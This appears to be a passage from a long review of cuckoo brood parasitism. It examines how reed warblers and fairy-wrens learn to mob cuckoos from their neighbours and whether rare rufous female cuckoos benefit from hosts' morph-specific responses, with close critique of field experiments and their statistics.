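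Only 14 pairs rejected an egg. Rejection varied strongly across the four groups (*P* < 0.001), and the difference came entirely from pairs that had seen a cuckoo both at their own nest and at their neighbours'. A cuckoo at the pair's own nest or an alarm over one at the neighbours' was not enough alone to increase rejection.

The pairs in that group had seen a cuckoo twice, however, and two sightings might have been enough even if neither was at a neighbour's nest. In a second experiment with 32 pairs, Thorogood and Davies showed some pairs a cuckoo twice at their own nest and a parrot at the neighbours', and showed others a cuckoo once at each nest. The second group still rejected more (*P* = 0.034), so it does seem to matter that one of the warnings comes from neighbours. The experiment produced only eight rejections, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

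Davies's threshold for rejecting a well-matched egg, a 19 per cent chance of parasitism, helps to explain why one warning might not be enough when cuckoos lay in only about 5 per cent of nests. Suppose, for illustration, that a hawk-like bird at the nest triples the odds that a cuckoo has laid there, and that an alarm next door independently triples them too. Either warning alone raises the chance from 5 to about 14 per cent, so the hosts should still accept the egg, but both together raise it to about 32 per cent, so they should reject it. If cuckoos lay in 20 per cent of nests, the chance is already about at the threshold, and one sighting raises it well above.

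Each warning is ambiguous. The bird at the nest might be a hawk, and even a real cuckoo sometimes only inspects a clutch or takes an egg without laying. A cuckoo at a neighbour's nest means the pair is probably in her territory, but she doesn't lay in every nest there.

The experiment also shows that researchers can miss social learning if they count only mobbing. In some earlier trials, warblers that had seen neighbours mob a cuckoo did not mob more at their own nests. Yet the neighbours' alarm could make pairs more willing to reject eggs, including pairs that did not mob.

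### Why secrecy pays

Because hosts need two warnings, a cuckoo has reason to hide from the neighbours as well as from the pair whose nest she is visiting. She lays over about two months, and many of her later targets live within earshot of the earlier ones. Neighbours that come to look when one pair mobs her have had one warning, and seeing her at their own nest will give them the other.

A female cuckoo can prevent either warning by going unnoticed. If the first pair doesn't notice her, the neighbours get no alarm. If they get an alarm but never see her at their own nest, they will probably accept her egg anyway. Suppose she visits two neighbouring nests in turn, and warblers notice half of her visits and always mob her when they do. The second pair then gets both warnings a quarter of the time. If stealth halves the share of visits that warblers notice, the chance of both warnings falls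 by three-quarters, to one in sixteen. This calculation leaves out other neighbours, whose alarms would make stealth even more valuable.

This may be why the female cuckoo is so quick and inconspicuous at the nest, even where the hosts are too small to hurt her. Stealth should benefit her most where nests are close together, because more pairs can hear each alarm. But mobbing doesn't seem to predict whether the hosts will reject her egg.

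### Fairy-wrens that had never met a cuckoo

The superb fairy-wren (*Malurus cyaneus*) is a ten-gram bird of south-eastern Australia that often breeds in groups of a female, a dominant male and up to five male helpers. Two small cuckoo species, Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo and the shining bronze-cuckoo, lay in its nests. Fairy-wrens don't reject the eggs but sometimes abandon a cuckoo chick.

*Learned recognition of brood parasitic cuckoos in the superb fairy-wren Malurus cyaneus* (Langmore, Feeney and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at four sites around Canberra, all within a radius of 3.5 km. Cuckoos were regular at two of the sites and rare at the other two, which had landscaped gardens and many people. At each nest the researchers put a freeze-dried shining bronze-cuckoo in a wire cage two metres away for five minutes, and a harmless honeyeater in a separate trial. Whole groups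 of fairy-wrens typically mobbed the cuckoo at the sites where cuckoos were regular, crawling over the cage and calling almost without pause. At the other two sites, most groups treated it much like the honeyeater.

Such a sharp difference over so short a distance is unlikely to be genetic. Young females settle an average of 940 m from home, and the gardens adjoin woodland where cuckoos breed, so the populations should mix. The fairy-wrens probably recognise cuckoos only after some kind of experience, but this comparison can't show whether they need to meet a cuckoo themselves or can learn from others.

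William Feeney and Naomi Langmore tested learning from others directly in a 2013 study. Bronze-cuckoos migrate, so fairy-wrens that hatch after the cuckoos leave can't see one until the next season. The researchers ringed 11 such birds and tested each before the cuckoos came back, as Feeney explains in The Conversation's *Superb fairy-wrens recognise an adult cuckoo … with some help*. They showed a cuckoo decoy to each young bird alone, then to its whole group, and then to the young bird alone again.

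In the first trial the young birds gave no alarm calls and showed no aggression. One hopped up to the cage holding the cuckoo and then went to sit on the nest. After watching experienced members of their group attack the decoy, the same birds called in alarm and mobbed it vigorously. Their response to a honeyeater did not change over the same three stages. The honeyeater is a weaker control than the parrot at Wicken, because Feeney and Langmore used it to check for the effect of repeated presentations, not to test whether fairy-wrens would learn to mob a harmless bird. But the main result is unusually clear, because the birds' earlier indifference makes it unlikely that they already recognised cuckoos as a threat.

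Having to learn puts young birds at a disadvantage. Cuckoos are more successful with females breeding for the first time, possibly because these females fail to recognise them. Langmore and colleagues note that first-time breeders also have fewer helpers and hide their nests less well, which could also explain the cuckoos' success.

### A whining call in 21 species

Fairy-wrens have a special call for cuckoos, a loud, rapid "whine". In *Learned use of an innate sound-meaning association in birds*, Feeney, Kennerley and colleagues (2025) compared recordings from 26 host species and found that 21 gave a distinctive whine to their brood parasites. These species last shared an ancestor about 53 million years ago. The great reed warbler and the Oriental reed warbler were among the few without a distinctive whine.

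The researchers then showed five decoys to 17 groups of fairy-wrens and 17 groups of white-browed scrubwrens, which host a different cuckoo. In five minutes, the fairy-wrens gave an average of 459 whines to a cuckoo and no more than 51 to a snake, falcon, currawong or honeyeater. The scrubwrens gave 214 to their cuckoo and no more than 8 to any other decoy. When the researchers played whines through a speaker, both species approached quickly, usually to within two metres, which would be dangerous if the caller had found a predator.

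Feeney and colleagues conclude that birds respond to the whine by instinct but have to learn when to give it. Young fairy-wrens don't whine at a cuckoo until they have watched others do it. The evidence that the response is instinctive comes from playing birds whines they could not have heard before. Two Australian hosts responded about as strongly to a Chinese species' whines as to their own, and two Chinese hosts did the same with Australian whines.

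This is good evidence that hosts need not learn each species' call separately, but less conclusive evidence that the response is instinctive. The birds were wild and already knew their own species' whine, so they might have responded to a foreign one because it sounded similar. A test in North America, where no bird is known to whine at parasites, avoids this problem, but its results were less clear. Yellow warblers responded no more to a fairy-wren's whine or to their own alarm calls than to a harmless thrush's song, so the test shows little about them. Other species nearby came to the whine about as often as to the warblers' alarm calls, perhaps because it resembles a distress call. Langmore and colleagues had noticed that fairy-wrens make much the same noise when caught in a net.

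An instinctive response to the whine could help explain how social learning starts. A young bird can be drawn to the sound without knowing what a cuckoo is, and when it arrives it finds the cuckoo under attack. It may also learn from another species. Living in cooperative groups did not predict which species whine, but hosts that whine tend to live where many parasites and hosts overlap. There, a bird's useful neighbours may include any small songbird that nests close by. Reed warblers' rasps also attract other birds, but they indicate less specifically what is there.

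### Knowing cuckoos, or knowing that one is near

The main objection to the learning account is that reed warblers may already recognise cuckoos. If so, a pair that sees its neighbours mob one would learn only that a cuckoo is in the area, and would mob more because the risk had gone up. Langmore and colleagues made this point about the 2009 experiment and considered its results consistent with either explanation.

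The objection is strong because the entire result at Wicken would follow from it. An alarm over a cuckoo should make warblers mob cuckoos and not parrots, and an alarm over a parrot should have no effect. The Italian results also fit, and the egg experiment fits particularly well, because warblers that watch a neighbour mob a cuckoo learn nothing about eggs themselves but do learn that a foreign egg is more likely. Thorogood and Davies also consider the other explanation, that the alarm helps warblers identify the hawk-like bird at their own nest as a cuckoo, but their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

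There is also independent evidence that warblers recognise cuckoos and track the risk of parasitism. Before any training, they mobbed cuckoos more than hawks or teal. *Direct and indirect assessment of parasitism risk by a cuckoo host* (Welbergen and Davies, 2012) compared Wicken with a site without cuckoos. Warblers at the second site mobbed the cuckoo decoy less, but at both sites they mobbed it more when their nest was near a tree from which a cuckoo could watch. They did not do this with harmless decoys, which suggests that even the birds at the site without cuckoos could recognise one. They might have met cuckoos elsewhere, since reed warblers migrate, but the ability is probably partly inherited.

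*The ghosts of parasitism past* reports similar evidence from the Australian reed warbler, a former host. The birds still defended their nests against 3D-printed brood parasites, but did not distinguish one parasitic species from another. Perhaps warblers inherit a rough idea of a brood parasite and learn the details. That would also fit the indifference to parrots at Wicken.

Risk alone does not fully explain how much warblers mob. Parasitism declines towards the end of the breeding season, but most studies have found no matching decline in mobbing, according to Tolman, Campobello and colleagues (2021) in *Reed Warbler Hosts Do Not Fine-Tune Mobbing Defenses During the Breeding Season*. They tested whether parents offset the lower risk by defending a brood more fiercely when there is little time left to replace it. This would make mobbing increase over the season in Finland, where cuckoos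 do not parasitise reed warblers, but the researchers found little sign of an increase at 120 nests.

The fairy-wrens provide better evidence that birds learn what a cuckoo is. The 11 young birds ignored the cuckoo completely until they had watched others attack it. The risk account could still explain this if the birds recognised the cuckoo by instinct but saw no reason to act until others raised the alarm. This is possible, but hard to reconcile with a bird that hops up to a cuckoo and then settles on its nest.

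A comparison by Langmore and colleagues addresses this reply more directly. In 2011, after two seasons in which cuckoos had failed to breed at one site, they tested 15 females there. All three that had experience of cuckoos from 2009 whined at the decoy, but only two of the 12 with no known experience did (*P* = 0.02). All 15 faced the same current risk, so a difference in risk cannot explain why the experienced females responded more. However, there were only three experienced females, and they were also older, which may have made them better defenders in general.

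Birds can learn to recognise enemies they could not have known by instinct. Researchers wearing distinctive masks trapped American crows, and crows that had not been trapped learned from others to mob people in those masks. A comparable experiment would let reed warblers watch their neighbours mob an invented bird, perhaps one with hawk-like bars and an unnatural colour.

What fairy-wrens learn may not apply to reed warblers, because bronze-cuckoos are small, distinctive and unlike any local predator. A fairy-wren risks little by attacking one, so it can mob whenever it recognises a cuckoo. A reed warbler may recognise a cuckoo fairly well and still hold back until other evidence makes a hawk less likely. Its neighbours could help by improving its recognition, by raising its estimate of the risk of parasitism, or both. *Data and code from: Relaxed selection diminishes social memory* (2026)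 gives some support to the second possibility, since among reed warblers that cuckoos do not parasitise, only birds that already mobbed responded to social information.

The distinction also affects whether a rare morph escapes, because a warbler that has only raised its estimate of local risk should be warier of every kind of cuckoo it recognises.

### How long the lesson lasts, and whether it is culture

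The researchers followed individual birds for only a short time. Feeney and Langmore completed all three stages with a fairy-wren in a single day when possible, according to the Australian National University's release *Wrens prove there's safety in numbers*. In Italy the final test came the day after the last staged attack. At Wicken, Thorogood and Davies checked the eggs three days after marking them. Their results show that the alarm affected the warblers' behaviour within that period, but not how long the warblers remembered it.

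The females at Canberra remembered cuckoos for about two years, but they may have learned from their own encounters, from other fairy-wrens or from both. The clearest long-term evidence again comes from the crows, which passed their hostility to masked people on to their young and remained hostile for at least five years.

Some biologists would call the crows' behaviour culture, by which they usually mean behaviour that spreads through social learning and persists in a group. The reed warbler experiments do not show this. Pairs learned from their neighbours, but the researchers did not test whether other pairs then learned from them, or whether any of the birds still acted on what they had learned the following year. Persistence would also be difficult because only 33 to 52 per cent of adult reed warblers at Wicken survive from one year to the next. Even at 50 per cent, only one in eight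 birds that learned in a given summer would be alive three years later, so the behaviour would persist only if newcomers kept learning it from the survivors.

The fairy-wrens come closer to having a culture. Their groups include birds of different ages, the young learn from the old, and groups a short flight apart respond to cuckoos quite differently. But birds at different sites also meet different numbers of cuckoos, which could produce the same pattern without any tradition. It is fair to say that both species learn socially, but premature to call this culture.

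## Field experiments with grey and rufous cuckoos

Reed warblers mob a cuckoo harder after watching their neighbours mob one, but the experiments that established this did not compare grey and rufous females. The rarer morph has an advantage only if warblers become wary of the form they have learned to recognise and do not generalise to the other. Thorogood and Davies tested whether warblers generalise in this way in Britain, and published the results in *Science* in August 2012.

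### What the neighbours mobbed, and what the watchers did next

Rufous females made up only about 1 per cent of female cuckoos at the study site, according to Trnka and Grim. Thorogood and Davies therefore controlled which morph a pair of warblers saw by placing a decoy of a grey or rufous female at a neighbouring nest, where the neighbours mobbed it. They then recorded how watching this changed the pair's response at its own nest to a grey cuckoo, a rufous cuckoo and a sparrowhawk, according to the University of Cambridge. Successive presentations were two hours apart.

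After their neighbours' alarm, warblers increased their mobbing only towards the cuckoo morph that the neighbours had mobbed. Testing each pair with all three decoys distinguishes this result from two broader effects. If the alarm had simply made warblers bolder, they should have mobbed all the decoys more, including the hawk. If it had made them warier of cuckoos in general, they should have mobbed both morphs more, but not the hawk. In the words of the paper's abstract, quoted on the birding site 10,000 Birds, "social learning is specific to the cuckoo morph that neighbors mob".

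This result helps answer the main objection to the earlier experiments, that warblers might already know what cuckoos look like and learn from an alarm only that one is nearby. If they already recognised both morphs, an alarm over a grey female should also have made them mob the rufous decoy more, but it did not. If they did not recognise the rufous female, which is plausible where she is so rare, watching neighbours mob one should have had no more effect than watching them mob a parrot, yet it had a greater effect. The warblers therefore seem to have learned something about the bird they saw being mobbed.

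A narrower version of the objection remains possible. Warblers might recognise both morphs and learn from an alarm which one is in the area. This would be useful because a female cuckoo usually keeps to her own laying area, so the next cuckoo to visit may well be the same bird. But the rarer morph benefits either way, because warblers that have learned what a grey cuckoo looks like, or that one is nearby, do not become more vigilant towards a rufous one.

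The rufous decoy also partly makes up for the parrot's weakness as a control. A rufous female has an unfamiliar colour but a cuckoo's shape and bars, and warblers did learn to mob her. So they may be ready to learn about a range of cuckoo-like birds, even though what they learn each time applies narrowly.

Sparrowhawks may explain why the lesson is so narrow, even though a rufous cuckoo is just as dangerous to a brood as a grey one. To a warbler, a grey cuckoo could look more like a sparrowhawk than like a rufous cuckoo. If so, a warbler that applied the lesson broadly enough to cover rufous females might also start attacking sparrowhawks, which could kill it. If this explanation is right, hosts in places without sparrowhawks should generalise more readily between the morphs. The 2012 experiment cannot test this because it took place where sparrowhawks were present.

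### How this would favour the rarer morph

When hosts mostly mob the cuckoo morphs they have met before, the rarer morph has an advantage, even if each pair learns only from its own encounters. Learning from neighbours increases that advantage, because every pair that witnesses an alarm becomes alert to the morph being mobbed but not to the other.

In a hypothetical example, 60 pairs of warblers nest in a line along a ditch and mob cuckoos on ten visits, nine by grey females and one by a rufous female. If only the visited pairs learn, 9 pairs (15 per cent) become alert to grey cuckoos and one (under 2 per cent) to rufous cuckoos. If the pair on each side also learns, and no pair witnesses two alarms, the numbers rise to 27 pairs (45 per cent) and 3 pairs (5 per cent). Learning from neighbours thus widens the gap between the morphs from about 13 percentage points to 40.

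These numbers are invented and depend on the assumption that an alert pair is harder to parasitise, as the correlation at Wicken Fen suggests. The advantage would also shrink if alarms were so common that nearly every pair had learned about both morphs. But the example shows why the range of an alarm matters as well as its accuracy. The more widely warblers spread a warning about one colour, the greater the advantage for cuckoos of the other colour.

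Comparisons between species fit this account loosely. Trnka and Grim note that about 12 per cent of cuckoo species have more than one colour morph, and that all of these are brood parasites. *The Evolution of Predator Resemblance in Avian Brood Parasites* reports that cuckoos with hawk-like features are more likely to be polymorphic. This would be expected if a second morph benefits when hosts start to recognise the first as a cuckoo. But the same association could arise if the second morph benefits by avoiding attacks from birds that attack anything that looks like a hawk.

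### How firm the 2012 result is

New Scientist's account of the experiment, in *Zoologger* (2012), describes the procedure a little differently. In this version, warblers joined in weakly when their neighbours mobbed a balsa-wood cuckoo. They attacked much more when the researchers moved the model to their own nest, but not if the researchers switched to the other morph during the move. The Cambridge account describes how watching neighbours changed a pair's response at its own nest. That comparison is more informative, because warblers probably defend their own nest harder than a neighbour's anyway. Both accounts report a morph-specific effect, and in the New Scientist version it held whether the switch was from grey to rufous or the reverse.

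Neither account gives the number of nests or the size of the increase in mobbing. These figures are especially important because the argument depends on a response that did not change. In a small sample, warblers could have become somewhat warier of the second morph without the researchers detecting it. Even if the increase was statistically significant for one morph and not for the other, the two increases might not differ significantly from each other. The experiment is good evidence that learning carries over poorly between the morphs, but weaker evidence that it doesn't carry over at all.

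For their later egg experiment, Thorogood and Davies used two virtually identical models of the grey cuckoo. If the 2012 models were equally uniform, a pair that increased its mobbing of the morph it had seen next door was responding to a nearly identical model, and may have taken it for the same individual. Live females vary more. *Female-female aggression and male responses to the two colour morphs* (Moskát, Hauber and colleagues, 2020) describes rufous females in Hungary that range from brown to bright orange-red. It would be useful to know whether a warbler that had watched its neighbours mob a bright rufous female would recognise a dull one. If not, even females of the same morph might gain from looking different from each other.

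Individual warblers also differed widely. In a commentary on the experiment, Johanna Mappes and Leena Lindström asked why, and how many birds must learn and share what they know for both morphs to persist. They also asked why rufous females remain scarce in Britain if rarity helps them, a question the experiment cannot resolve.

### Grey against rufous at one nest

To study the morphs, Trnka and Grim instead made great reed warblers choose between two targets. They mounted two stuffed birds 80 cm apart, each half a metre from the nest and facing it. They counted blows for one minute, starting when a warbler first struck either target. They ran 126 trials at 93 nests in south-western Slovakia in 2011 and 2012, using seven pairings of grey cuckoo, rufous cuckoo, sparrowhawk, kestrel and turtle dove.

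The researchers showed two decoys together because great reed warblers attack almost any intruder, so showing one at a time would reveal little about which they consider worse. Pairing the decoys also meant that the same birds judged both at the same moment, and the one-minute trials ended before the birds started to lose interest. The researchers ran the trials in the morning, on the first day of incubation, at nests without a cuckoo egg, and randomised which decoy stood on which side. At 33 nests they ran a second trial the next day with a different pairing.

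In 18 trials the warblers had a choice between a grey and a rufous female, and in 13 of them (72 per cent) they struck the grey one more. The difference was significant (*P* = 0.035) in a test that also uses the size of the difference in each trial, but the result is not strong. If one counts only which bird took more blows, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 5 would occur by chance about one time in ten.

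The warblers at these nests still attacked rufous females often. Trnka and Grim's statistical model, which combines all the trials, implies roughly 27 blows a minute for a grey cuckoo, 23 for a kestrel, 21 for a rufous cuckoo, 11 for a sparrowhawk and 5 for a dove. The warblers struck the rufous female more than the dove in 15 of 16 trials. Trnka also found a rufous female dead under a great reed warbler nest at the site. If being less common protected rufous females there, it reduced attacks on them by perhaps a fifth.

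A choice test can also exaggerate the difference, because a warbler hitting one decoy can't hit the other at the same time. A real female cuckoo usually arrives without one of the other colour beside her, and the warblers may then attack her about as hard whatever her colour. The trials with doves are closer to this situation, since the cuckoo was the only serious target. The warblers still seemed to attack grey females more in those trials, but the comparison is between different nests.

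### Does the rufous female mimic a kestrel?

In 1953 the Finnish zoologist Paavo Voipio suggested that rufous female cuckoos gain protection by resembling the common kestrel, which has a chestnut back. Under this kestrel mimicry hypothesis, each morph mimics a different bird of prey. Each might do best where the bird it mimics is common, so rufous females could have an advantage in open country with many kestrels. Both morphs could then persist even if hosts learned nothing from their neighbours.

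If the disguise works, hosts should respond to a rufous cuckoo as they do to a kestrel. Trnka and Grim's results seem to fit this prediction. The warblers clearly distinguished grey cuckoos from sparrowhawks, but their responses to rufous cuckoos and kestrels did not differ significantly (*P* = 0.20). Trnka and Grim concluded that the warblers were "completely unable" to tell rufous cuckoos from kestrels.

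This conclusion is too strong. The warblers struck the kestrel more than the rufous cuckoo in 70 per cent of 20 trials, nearly the same as the 72 per cent in which they struck the grey cuckoo more than the rufous one. Only the preference for striking the grey cuckoo was significant, because the test also depends on the size of the differences, but 20 trials are too few to rule out a modest ability to tell a kestrel from a rufous cuckoo. Even identical responses would not show that the warblers had confused the two, because a bird that recognises two enemies may hit both as hard as it can.

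Looking like a kestrel would not help much at these nests either, since the warblers attacked kestrels almost as hard as grey cuckoos. Kestrels mostly eat voles, so attacking one is less risky for a warbler than attacking a sparrowhawk. Trnka and Grim reasoned that if this difference in risk drove the warblers' behaviour, the warblers should have attacked rufous females more than grey ones, but they did the opposite. This reasoning works only if the warblers mistake both morphs for birds of prey, and they evidently did not mistake the grey one.

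A later experiment by the same team is stronger evidence against the hypothesis. Trnka, Trnka and Grim (2015), in *Do rufous common cuckoo females indeed mimic a predator?*, tested house sparrows and tree sparrows, which are unsuitable as cuckoo hosts and so have little reason to recognise cuckoos. The sparrows feared grey cuckoos, sparrowhawks and kestrels but ignored rufous cuckoos, as they did collared doves, so they clearly did not mistake the rufous female for a kestrel. The researchers also point out that small birds recognise grey cuckoos by their yellow eyes and barred underparts, and that kestrels have neither.

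The sparrows' responses suggest that a rufous female loses much of the protection of looking like a hawk, even though she is barred and has the same shape as a grey one. Grey colouring may be necessary to the disguise, as a roughly hawk-like body was for the tits that ignored bars on a dove. However, a small bird that doesn't know the rufous female may see no danger at all, which helps her only while hosts remain ignorant. A grey female can still make warblers hesitate after they have learned to suspect her, because she might be a hawk. Rarity should matter more to a rufous female because she lacks this added protection.

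Trnka and colleagues suggest a simpler origin for the rufous colour. Rufous females look very like young cuckoos, so the morph may have arisen when some females kept their juvenile colouring as adults. This would explain how the morph began without a model to mimic, but not why it has lasted. Negative frequency-dependent selection could preserve the colour even if it first appeared for an unrelated reason.

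### The match between attacks and morphs

Trnka and Grim also compared how hard the warblers attacked each morph with how common it was. They subtracted the warblers' attacks on doves from their attacks on cuckoos to remove the aggression that any intruder would provoke. The remainder was about 1.7 times as high for grey females as for rufous ones, and grey females were also about 1.7 times as common. Trnka and Grim suggest that warblers may attack each morph in direct proportion to how often they meet it.

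The second figure comes from a count of eight females in 2012, five grey and three rufous. If one grey bird had been rufous, the ratio would have been 1, and if one rufous bird had been grey, it would have been 3. Sightings from earlier years also included more grey than rufous females, which supports the direction of the difference but not its size.

The attack ratio is uncertain too. It compares 18 nests where the warblers saw a grey cuckoo and a dove with 16 trials that paired a rufous cuckoo with a dove. Without subtracting the dove's score, the ratio falls to about 1.3, as Trnka and Grim acknowledge. Subtracting that score in their statistical model gives about 1.4. They describe 1.3 as similar to 1.7, but with such an imprecise count, almost any ratio somewhat above 1 would have seemed to match.

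There is also no particular reason to expect the two ratios to be equal. A warbler might learn a morph thoroughly after only one or two encounters. It would then attack a fairly common morph as hard as a very common one, and only a morph it had hardly ever met would escape attack. The warblers' preference for attacking the grey female is informative, but the agreement between the two ratios adds very little to it.

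### Four sites compared

If hosts attack what they know, they should attack whichever morph is more common locally more strongly. Honza and colleagues had looked for this pattern in 2006 by showing both morphs to great reed warblers at Lužice in the Czech Republic, where about 90 per cent of female cuckoos were grey, and at Apaj in Hungary, where about 60 per cent were rufous. Trnka and Grim combined those results with their own and those of the British experiment.

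| Site and host | Grey females (%) | Sparrowhawks present | Response to grey | Response to rufous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, reed warbler | 99 | Yes | Calls 50 | Calls 38 |
| Czech Republic, great reed warbler | 90 | Yes | Calls 65, attacks 17 | Calls 79, attacks 21 |
| Slovakia, great reed warbler | 60 | No | Attacks 76 | Attacks 24 |
| Hungary, great reed warbler | 40 | No | Calls 93, attacks 50 | Calls 97, attacks 73 |

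Responses to the two morphs can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the studies measured them differently. The Slovak figures add up to 100, so they are probably shares of a total, while the Czech and Hungarian figures appear to be percentages of nests where warblers called or attacked. The British study counted calls and bill snaps, and it tested a smaller species.

Hosts responded more to the more common morph in Britain, Slovakia and Hungary. In Hungary that morph is rufous, so a general dislike of grey birds cannot explain the result there. In the Czech Republic, the warblers responded slightly more to the rarer, rufous morph, but the difference was not significant. Honza and colleagues found no clear difference in physical attacks on the two morphs at either of their sites. Moskát and colleagues cite the 2006 study as evidence that hosts are less aggressive to rufous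 females where grey ones are common, but the Czech difference was, if anything, in the opposite direction.

The better evidence from 2006 comes from comparing responses to each morph between the two sites. After allowing for the warblers' aggression towards a pigeon, Honza and colleagues found that the warblers were more aggressive to rufous females in Hungary than in the Czech Republic, but responded about the same to grey females at both sites. Rufous females made up about six times as large a share of the cuckoos in Hungary, so the warblers were more aggressive to this morph where it was more common.

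But Hungary also had many more cuckoos, which laid in around half of great reed warbler nests near Apaj. Heavier parasitism could be expected to make warblers more aggressive to both morphs, so it does not easily explain why only the response to rufous females increased. Warblers may respond to the number of cuckoos of each colour they meet rather than the proportions. Because Hungary had more cuckoos in total, a warbler there might meet about as many grey females as a Czech warbler would, even though grey females made up a smaller share. This fits a learning account well, but with only two sites, any other difference between them could be responsible.

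If hosts attacked each morph in proportion to how often they met it, the ratio of grey to rufous would be the same for attacks as for cuckoos. The table shows a close match in Hungary, where the ratio was 0.67 for cuckoos and 0.68 for attacks. In Britain, grey females were 99 times as common as rufous ones, but the response to them was only 1.3 times as strong. In the Czech Republic, grey females were nine times as common, but the response to them was weaker than to rufous females. The British figures suggest that warblers mob even a very unfamiliar morph, so rarity may give a rufous female only a moderate advantage.

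Sparrowhawks further complicate the comparison because they are present at the two sites where nearly all females are grey and absent from the two where rufous females are common. Ordinary hawk mimicry would predict this pattern, since looking like a sparrowhawk should be most useful where small birds have sparrowhawks to fear. Trnka and Grim argue that the local mix of cuckoos matters more to hosts than the local birds of prey, and the British warblers' stronger response to grey females supports them. But four sites are too few to separate the two influences, especially when one has a different host. Separating them would require a site with many sparrowhawks and many rufous cuckoos, or few of both.

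### How the scoring changes the answer

Trnka and Grim attribute some of the disagreement to how researchers measured attacks. Trnka and Grim counted blows, while Honza and colleagues recorded only whether the warblers struck the decoy at all. When Trnka and Grim rescored their own trials the second way, some differences disappeared, including the one between grey and rufous decoys (*P* rose from 0.035 to 1.00).

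This is a fair criticism of yes-or-no scores where nearly every pair attacks. It probably applies to the Hungarian calls, since warblers called at more than nine in ten decoys of either morph, which left little room for a difference. It applies less well to physical attacks. Trnka and Grim write that almost all great reed warblers in Hungary attacked the grey morph, but their table gives 50% for attacks and 93% for calls. In the Czech Republic, attack rates for the two morphs were only 17% and 21%. The yes-or-no score could still have missed a difference in how hard the Czech birds struck, but not because nearly all of them attacked.

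The order of presentation may also matter. Honza and colleagues showed the decoys one after another, 15 minutes apart, so a warbler's reaction to the first could have affected its reaction to the second. Trnka and Grim avoided this problem by showing both decoys together, but the warbler then had to divide its attention between them.

A cuckoo's colour may also affect defences other than mobbing. York (2024), in *Costly conspicuousness reveals benefits of sexual dimorphism in brood parasitic diederik cuckoos*, studied a South African cuckoo whose male is bright, with a white breast and red eyes, and whose female is duller. York painted one egg at each of 36 nests of a host, the southern red bishop, and placed a model of a male cuckoo, a female cuckoo or a harmless bulbul at the entrance. The bishops noticed the male and female cuckoos equally readily, and their attacks on the two did not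 differ. But a pair was more likely to reject the painted egg when the female bishop had seen a male cuckoo than when she had seen a female one.

The male cuckoo lays no eggs, so the bishops apparently treated a conspicuous cuckoo as a warning that a parasitic egg might follow. The female's dull plumage kept them from treating her as such a warning, though it did not protect her from attack. The sample was small, with 12 nests for each model and some missing egg checks, and the experiment compared the sexes rather than two kinds of female. Still, it suggests that a rufous common cuckoo's eggs could be more likely to escape rejection even where hosts mob both morphs equally. The Wicken experiments on neighbours and egg rejection used only grey cuckoos, so they cannot show whether warblers are slower to reject an egg after seeing a rufous cuckoo.

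### Rarity and learning are separate claims

The Slovak and Hungarian results support the claim that hosts respond less to the rarer morph, though the Czech site is an exception. These results provide almost no evidence about whether learning from neighbours causes the difference. A great reed warbler that attacks grey females harder may have learned about them from its neighbours, but it may equally have met more of them at its own nest, this year or in earlier ones. An inherited tendency to react to grey, barred birds could also explain the Slovak preference, though not the Hungarian one.

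Only the 2012 experiment tests the second claim, because Thorogood and Davies chose which morph the neighbours mobbed. It shows that social learning can produce a morph-specific response in reed warblers within a few hours. It can't show how much of the difference in hosts' responses to the morphs in a natural population comes from learning from neighbours, since personal experience would change those responses in the same direction.

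One way to find out would be to repeat the experiment on great reed warblers at a site such as Apaj, where both morphs are common. If warblers there already know both from their own encounters, their neighbours' alarms should teach them little more, and a pair that watched its neighbours mob a grey female might well attack a rufous one too. Scoring attacks on live cuckoos would also help, since *Host nest defence does not act as selective agent against plumage polymorphism* reports no significant difference in how often grey and rufous females filmed at great reed warbler nests gained access.

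## Filmed nest visits, morph counts and genomes

Decoys show how hosts react to a cuckoo's colour, but not whether live cuckoos of the rarer colour do better, as they should if rarity is an advantage. Marcel Honza and colleagues filmed wild female cuckoos visiting great reed warbler nests for *Host nest defence does not act as selective agent against plumage polymorphism* (2024). They worked among fishponds in the south-eastern Czech Republic during the 2020–2022 breeding seasons.

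### Grey and rufous females on film

One camera stood less than a metre from each nest, and another filmed the surroundings from 4–10 m away. At most nests the researchers filmed from the day the warblers finished building until the end of laying. For each visit they recorded the cuckoo's colour, how many warblers were present, whether the warblers struck her, and whether she touched the nest, which counted as gaining access. A cuckoo that gained access might lay, take eggs or only inspect the clutch.

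The warblers were about equally likely to attack grey and rufous female cuckoos, and the two morphs did not differ significantly in how often they reached the nest. Cuckoos sometimes failed to reach the nest when at least one warbler was present, but they succeeded on all 29 visits when both were away.

Honza and colleagues tested two ideas that make opposite predictions. If looking like a hawk protects the grey female, warblers should attack her less than the rufous one. If being rare protects the rufous female, they should attack her less than the grey one. Equal treatment counts against both ideas unless the two effects cancel out, which is unlikely because these warblers readily attack hawks too.

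The test of whether rufous females go unnoticed is less convincing. Honza and colleagues reasoned that a morph that evades attention should make up a larger share of visits when no warbler is present, and they found no such excess. But a warbler that is away feeding has no chance to recognise a cuckoo. Its absence depends on its own routine and the cuckoo's timing, which have no obvious connection with the cuckoo's colour.

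Recording only whether great reed warblers attack is also a crude way to measure their response to cuckoos. For *Fast and furious* (2021), Jelínek, Šulc and colleagues filmed 168 cases of parasitism at 102 nests. Cuckoos avoided mobbing in 62 per cent of cases, but warblers that spotted one almost always attacked. A yes-or-no record can't show whether they strike a rufous female less hard or a few seconds later. When Trnka and Grim scored their decoy trials this way, the difference between the morphs did not show up.

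The films may also have missed some failed attempts by cuckoos to reach the nest. Reeds sometimes hid cuckoos from the farther camera, so the researchers analysed only recordings from the near one. These would not show a cuckoo that warblers drove off several metres from the nest. If warblers drove off one morph this way more often than the other, the difference between morphs would look smaller in the films than it really was.

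Visits by rufous females were probably few. Koleček, Šulc and colleagues netted 20 adult females in the same fishpond area, and only 5 were rufous (*Rufous Common Cuckoo chicks are not always female*, 2018). Suppose warblers were present at 45 visits by grey females and 15 by rufous ones, and kept the cuckoo off at a third of the grey visits and a fifth of the rufous. Rufous females would then have failed 13 percentage points less often. But the 95 per cent interval for that difference would run from 11 points in favour of the grey morph to 38 in favour of the rufous, so even an advantage of this size would not be statistically significant. The data set also has no column for individual females, and a few rufous birds may account for many of the visits.

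The rarity account predicts that the two morphs do equally well wherever their proportions have stabilised, so even a very large sample with the same result would not refute it. If a fifth to a quarter of females at the Czech ponds are rufous, warblers there have plenty of opportunity to learn about both morphs. The films make it unlikely that rufous females have a large advantage at that frequency, but they can't show how rufous females fare where only one female in a hundred is rufous.

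### Would reed warblers treat the morphs alike?

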